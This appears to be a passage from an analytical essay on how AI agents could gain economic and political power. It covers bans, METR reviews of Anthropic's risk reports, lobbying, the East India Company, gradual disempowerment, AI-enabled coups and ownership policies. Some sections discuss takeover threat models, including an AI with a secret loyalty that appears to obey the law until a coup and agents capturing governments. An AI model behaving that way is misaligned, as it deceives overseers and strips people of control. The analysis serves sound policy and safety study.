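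Sytsma then estimated how much the Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be worth to make up for the lost output. The estimates ranged from 1.2 times annual output in 2025 for a very cautious planner to 2.8 times for a bold one. They rose to between 2.4 and 7.7 times if the difference in growth continued after 2045. Sytsma assumed throughout that the agents are safe and do what people want, so the estimates leave out the risks that the ban is meant to prevent.

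The formula Sytsma uses for the bold planner's attitude to risk implies that a roughly 10% chance of agents destroying all output over the period would cancel their whole economic advantage. For most of the more cautious planners in the study, any chance of losing everything would be too high. These calculations count only output, so a planner who also cared about people's lives or freedom would accept less risk.

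Judging by the same numbers, a ban would probably be hard to enforce between countries. According to Sytsma, having agents that can multiply one month sooner is worth about 5% of a year's output, or $1.4 trillion for the United States. A country that broke an international ban and got a year's lead might therefore gain more than half its annual output, and few penalties short of war are that large. Compromise may not help much either, because a government that allowed a few agents would get little of the benefit and would face constant pressure to allow more. In the simulations, economies where agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce grew only slightly faster than the Tool World, while those where they made up more than 90% eventually grew at least 25 percentage points faster.

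### What outsiders can check today

Some evidence about present enforcement capacity comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models of July 2026 carried a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned goals. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

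The review was fairly brief, relied on Anthropic's own report, and concerned catastrophe rather than control of an economy. It still bears on enforcement because an assurance based on the models' limited ability stops holding as they become more capable. In Perrier's terms, the July models were safe because the factor was still low, and each more capable model raises it unless the safeguards also improve.

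Outsiders may also learn about a change late. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk from speeding up AI research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR saw extensive confidential data for the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers can't check the reasoning.

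Hadfield and Koh say that access to companies' secrets matters more for regulating AI than for regulating most products. An official can crash-test a car without knowing how the manufacturer designed it. But testing a finished AI model reveals little about the data and methods behind it, and universities and governments can't afford to train a leading model themselves. They would give regulators this access, as tax and drug inspectors have now, but they warn that companies might manipulate what they hand over, as banks tend to do in official stress tests.

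Promises that a company makes to itself are weaker still. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it needed the flexibility. Perhaps it did, but it could drop the commitment because nobody else had the power to enforce it. METR, for example, can publish a warning, but it can't fine a developer or keep a model off the market.

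## Changing the rules: whether the strongest actor ends up writing them

A legislature can repeal a cap on fishing licences as easily as it can pass one. An agent that has ten licences and wants a hundred could break the cap and risk a penalty, or it could get the cap changed and buy the other ninety openly. Courts and inspectors would then protect its new licences, because they enforce whatever the legislature decides.

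### From wealth to political power

Influence over a rule is cheapest to buy when the rule matters a great deal to one party and very little to each of the others. Suppose that repealing the cap would earn the agent $500 million and cost 100 million people $10 each through higher fish prices. The public would lose twice what the agent gained. But no shopper would spend more than $10 to save the cap, while the agent could spend $100 million on lobbyists and still make $400 million from the repeal.

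In *AI's railroad to corruption*, Zuckerman warns that the power of the largest AI companies could revive the corrupt politics of America's Gilded Age, the decades of rapid industrial growth after the Civil War. In 1867 and 1868, for example, the congressman Oakes Ames sold fellow congressmen cheap shares in the company that was building the Union Pacific railroad, which depended on federal subsidies.

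Elections are harder to buy than obscure rules. The 2024 US federal elections cost about $16 billion, which an agent with $1 trillion and an 8% annual return would earn in roughly ten weeks. But Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own money on the 2020 Democratic primaries and won only American Samoa.

An agent that was good at persuasion might need less money. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, so Al Gore would have won if 269 Bush voters had switched to him. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, points out that AI could also protect voters by checking politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements. This protection depends on who controls the AI. If most voters ask the same AI whether a candidate is lying, it has more influence than any newspaper.

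An agent can also gain power by making itself useful to a government. Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) describes political institutions as slow. A government that wanted to move faster might let AI draft its bills, assess benefit claims and collect taxes, and each change might improve the service. But if the tax office dismissed its 50,000 staff and training replacements took four years, the government could not get rid of the AI without risking most of its revenue. Ministers would also have nobody else to ask if they doubted the AI's advice on tax law.

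A government may also give way to an agent because it fears what the agent would stop doing. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1977 that business has this power even when it doesn't lobby, since officials know that investment and jobs will disappear if they displease investors. An AI that produced a third of a country's output would have much more of this power.

Governments can still give AI companies orders. In 2026 the US government told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most capable models. Within hours the company disabled both models for every customer, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. If a power grid had depended on those models, officials might have hesitated to give the order.

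### The East India Company in Bengal

The English East India Company is the best-known case of a business that became a government. Elizabeth I chartered it on 31 December 1600 and gave a group of London merchants a monopoly of English trade with Asia. To protect its privileges, the company gave gifts to powerful people in England. Its spending on these gifts rose from about £1,200 a year before 1688 to nearly £90,000 in 1693, when its charter was in danger.

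In India the Company traded mostly by permission of the Mughal emperors and their governors. In 1717 the emperor Farrukhsiyar exempted it from customs duties in Bengal in return for 3,000 rupees a year. Its employees also used the exemption for their private trade, which cost the nawab, Bengal's ruler, a good deal of revenue.

The nawab Siraj ud-Daulah captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta in 1756. Robert Clive retook it, then conspired with Bengal's leading bankers and with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's generals. At Plassey in 1757, Clive's 3,000 men faced about 50,000, but most of those served under the conspirators and didn't fight. The Company made Mir Jafar nawab and collected enormous payments from him. When he fell behind on the payments, the Company replaced him with Mir Qasim.

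In 1763 Mir Qasim tried to give local merchants a fair chance by abolishing internal customs duties for everybody, so the Company's exemption was no longer an advantage. The Company objected, went to war with him and won.

In 1765 the emperor Shah Alam II granted the East India Company, which had defeated him the year before, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The emperor was to receive 2.6 million rupees a year, and Robert Clive expected the Company to clear £1.65 million. The Company could now buy Indian cloth with Indian taxes instead of silver from London. The emperor was still sovereign in law, and the Company put Shah Alam's name on coins until 1835. When famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770, the Company kept collecting taxes. Estimates of the death toll range from about one million to ten million.

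Parliament brought the Company under control slowly. In 1772 the Company nearly ran out of money and asked the government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the next year and began to supervise its rule in India. The Company's supporters helped defeat a stricter bill in 1783, but an act of 1784 gave a government board authority over its political decisions. Parliament ended most of the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833. The Crown took over the Company's territory in 1858, after a rebellion that began among its Indian soldiers.

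### What restrained the Company

The Company's rise supports several of the pessimists' claims. A narrow exemption from customs duties gave it a reason to fight over who governed, and it went from trader to tax collector within eight years of Plassey. It kept the old legal order in place and ruled through it. Mir Qasim's defeat shows how a strong participant may respond when someone makes the rules fairer.

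The East India Company won in Bengal because it had an army and local bankers' money, its opponent's generals had deserted him, and the Mughal empire was already breaking up. It did not win by being cleverer than everyone else there. Its own employees enriched themselves at its expense, which helped bring it close to bankruptcy. A superintelligence might start without an army, but it might also avoid that kind of financial trouble.

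Parliament succeeded because it was stronger than the Company, which depended on British loans, the Royal Navy and a charter that expired. From 1793 the charter ran for 20 years at a time, and Parliament took away a privilege at each of the next two renewals. The holder of an expiring licence has to persuade a majority to renew it, rather than just block its repeal. Governments could put the same kind of expiry date on the licence of any AI that ran a power grid or a tax office.

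Nobody in Bengal had that kind of power over the Company. After Parliament subdued it, Bengal's people remained under British rule until 1947. The British government had also taken £400,000 a year of the proceeds from 1767, which for some time gave it a reason to leave the Company alone. People under an AI would need an outside power stronger than the AI and on their side. If the AI dominated only one country, another country might be strong enough but not be on those people's side.

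### Losing influence without a takeover

The Company's directors and employees wanted money and power, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI tried to take it and nobody broke the law.

They argue that states serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and armies, and put up with being governed. If wage earners supply 60% of a government's revenue, a general strike will soon leave it unable to pay its soldiers. If AI companies supply 95%, and machines do the soldiers' work, ministers can wait for the strike to end. People may still have the vote, but the state has one less practical reason to respect it.

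States that live on oil give some idea of the result. Economists call them rentier states because their income comes from a resource instead of taxes on their citizens' work. Kuwait provides its citizens with free healthcare and, in most cases, a government job. These benefits continued after its emir dissolved the elected parliament in May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Norway also has a great deal of oil, but it was a well-established democracy before it found any and has remained one. This suggests that institutions can survive such wealth if they are strong when it arrives.

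Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* describes how ordinary business decisions could lead in the same direction. A battery company replaces its inventor with a design program, its workers with robots and its chief executive with an AI. An automated fund buys the company's shares. Eventually the company's customers are other automated firms, whose trucks need batteries. Every step raises profits, and nobody decides to remove people from the economy.

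Kulveit and colleagues add that the losses reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers lobby for rules that suit automation, and politicians who rely on AI advice may beat those who don't. If people asked the state to tax the companies and pay everyone an income, they would depend on the state for everything just as their influence over it was weakening.

No single AI would set the terms, so this would not be domination by one agent. The difference might not matter much to a family that could not change those terms, but it would matter for prevention. A cap on any one owner or monitoring for a hostile AI would miss a change that thousands of firms and ministries brought about together.

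### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out conflict. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, each change strengthens the next and meets little resistance. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and sometimes reverse a trend, and expects the mere anticipation of very advanced AI to cause serious social disruption. Some resistance has already begun, and Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes the struggle over who controls AI's power as a test of democratic accountability.

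People can oppose a data centre by contesting the land, electricity and, usually, local permit it needs. They would find it harder to organise against a tax office's gradual reliance on AI, which is less visible. Resistance also has to come while people can still win, because a strike that would stop production in 2026 would not stop it after full automation.

Another objection is that states already support many people who don't work. More than half of Americans have no job at any given time, including children, pensioners and carers, according to the introduction to Bruenig (2026), *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*. Bruenig argues that countries already know how to deal with economic insecurity, and that more productive technology makes this easier.

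Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, explain how such support could last even if nobody's work were valuable. A rich person who stops paying taxes today faces a legal system funded by other taxpayers, who keep paying partly because they would face it too if they stopped. Robot owners might keep one another paying taxes forever in the same way. But Trammell and Ho accept that people might want a stronger guarantee, because a shock or a new bargain among the rich could end the arrangement.

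Full automation would also remove some of the reasons people now fund welfare states. Workers pay for pensions partly because they expect to grow old, and for schools partly because children will grow up to be workers. The owners of an automated economy would have neither of these reasons to pay.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that AGI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If governments always need human officials, those officials can always refuse an order. This objection is less convincing against a superintelligence, which could do the officials' work itself.

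Kulveit and colleagues are therefore more persuasive about what people would lose than about whether they would lose it. Similarly, *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions under AGI as a tail risk, an unlikely but very severe outcome.

### Large organisations run by few people

The economist Roger Myerson, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hurwicz for mechanism design, gives a more specific account of how AI could weaken democracy. *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Myerson, 2026) divides workers into networkers, who could work from home during the covid-19 pandemic, and caretakers, who had to be physically present. Networkers receive text, data and images, apply what they know, and send out more text, data and images, which AI can learn to do.

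Earlier inventions had the opposite effect. Motors replaced muscles, while electric communication made human judgement more useful by carrying information over long distances. During the twentieth century, a much larger share of people worked in the offices that run big organisations, and Myerson suggests that this literate middle class may have helped democracy to spread. If AI replaces those workers, companies and ministries can grow larger while fewer people direct them. A minister who once had to give orders that most of 10,000 officials would accept could instead rely on 50 chosen for their loyalty.

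Myerson recommends strengthening the local foundations of political institutions. In earlier work on federalism, he argued that elected local governments help keep national leaders honest, because a mayor who governs well becomes a credible rival for higher office. Local power also makes capture take more work. The United States has about 90,000 local governments, including school boards, and an agent that had won over one federal department would still have to deal with many of them. If caretaking remains human work for longer, people will keep some bargaining power in the places where they do it.

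Lehrer and de Quesada Covey (2026), in *AI Needs a Grange*, also want local communities to make the important decisions about AI, and take the American agrarian movement as their model. The Grange, an association of farmers founded in 1867, helped persuade several Midwestern states in the 1870s to limit what railways and grain warehouses could charge. The Supreme Court upheld such limits in 1877. It later barred states from setting rates for journeys between states, and Congress created a federal railway regulator in 1887. The farmers changed the rules even though they were much poorer than the railway owners, but they had votes and the railways needed their grain.

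Towns can also undercut one another. If an agent offers a data centre and $20 million a year in taxes to whichever of ten towns scrutinises it least, each town has a reason to be less strict than its neighbours. Local control therefore works better with some national rules that no town can waive. Myerson also suggests taxing AI to subsidise human education, since people will have less reason to study if employers pay less for what they learn.

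### People who seize power with AI

A small group of people could reach the same position deliberately. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that would-be dictators have always needed cooperation from many others, and that AI could remove this need. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but the coup collapsed within three days. Members of an elite KGB unit were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament, whereas machines built to obey would have done it.

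Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state or a company's chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to one person. Someone who helps build an AI could give it a secret loyalty that would remain after an army or ministry adopted it. A few people could also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons while everyone else had weaker systems. They recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems.

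The proposal for law-following AI addresses openly loyal systems, but an AI with a secret loyalty could defeat it by appearing to obey the law until the coup.

Whether this counts as domination by an AI depends on who could stop whom. If a general can switch the AI off and remain in power, the general dominates the economy and the AI is a weapon. If the general relies on the AI to run the army, collect taxes and report what is happening, the general may be closer to Shah Alam II, in whose name the Company governed. *All Watched Over* (2026) raises the same question about AGI in general, namely whether the ruler would be the company that owns the data centre or the AI itself. A person might start as the ruler and become a figurehead without noticing. A human dictator would at least grow old and die, although an AI could go on enforcing the dictator's wishes afterwards.

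### Ownership, transfers and constitutional limits

Several proposals aim to give people claims on an automated economy that are hard to cancel. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies on welfare and resilience, agency and democratic empowerment, durability in different scenarios, and feasibility. Judging agency separately from welfare is important because a policy can give people a good income but no power. A pension of $40,000 a year buys a family the same things whether it comes from shares they own or from a ruler's generosity, but a ruler who grants it can also change the amount.

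Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control each gives people over capital (the machines, buildings and companies that would produce most income). The table follows their ranking.

| Policy | What people receive | Their means of protecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Cash from the state | Votes in elections |
| Public wealth fund | Dividends on shares that the state owns | Votes in elections, plus the state's votes as a shareholder |
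| Basic capital | Shares of their own | Votes in elections and as shareholders |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Shares, plus devices that can shut down particular machines | All of these, plus the power to stop production |

AI executives disagree about how far down this list to go. According to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026), Amodei suggests paying for a basic income with taxes on AI companies or on capital gains, while OpenAI's Sam Altman no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone are enough and favours giving citizens a stake in AI's output. A separate Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 measures and recommends building on a negative income tax, which pays people part of the gap between their income and a threshold. With a threshold of $30,000 and a rate of 50%, someone who earns nothing receives $15,000. A negative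 income tax gives people no more control over capital than a basic income does.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that under full automation, only policies that target the ownership of capital or the income from it would reduce inequality. Taxing capital to fund a basic income narrows the gap in people's incomes after taxes and transfers, but does not change the gap in what they earn from capital. Spreading ownership of capital more widely narrows both gaps.

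Cash payments are easy to cut. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue in a public fund since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which reduced each resident's payment to $1,022. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but doesn't guarantee residents the income from it. The state supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature must approve the dividend each year and that the governor can veto it.

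Individual shares would have avoided that veto, but people can lawfully lose control of those too. They might sell their shares, which is why some proposals restrict sales. Or the company might issue new shares to other investors. If people own half of a company whose share count grows by 3% a year, and they buy none of the new shares, their stake will fall to about 24% after 25 years. Small shareholders also find it hard to act together. Trammell and Ho note that a public fund could vote on behalf of millions of people, but an agent could then control those votes by capturing only the fund.

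Kill switches would restore something like the power to strike. If a million people could each shut down one millionth of a country's machines, an agent would have to keep most of them content. Trammell and Ho offer the idea mainly to illustrate how far control could go, and acknowledge that it would be immensely risky if done badly. An agent could also pay people to hand over their switches, or build new machines without them.

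A constitution can put such claims beyond the reach of an ordinary majority. Amending the US constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 of the 50 states. An agent that wanted to abolish a constitutional right to own shares in AI companies would therefore need 38 states to agree, and any 13 could block it. But the same protection would cover any rule that an agent got into the constitution first. The 13 smallest states, which have less than 5% of the American population, could keep that rule in force by refusing to repeal it.
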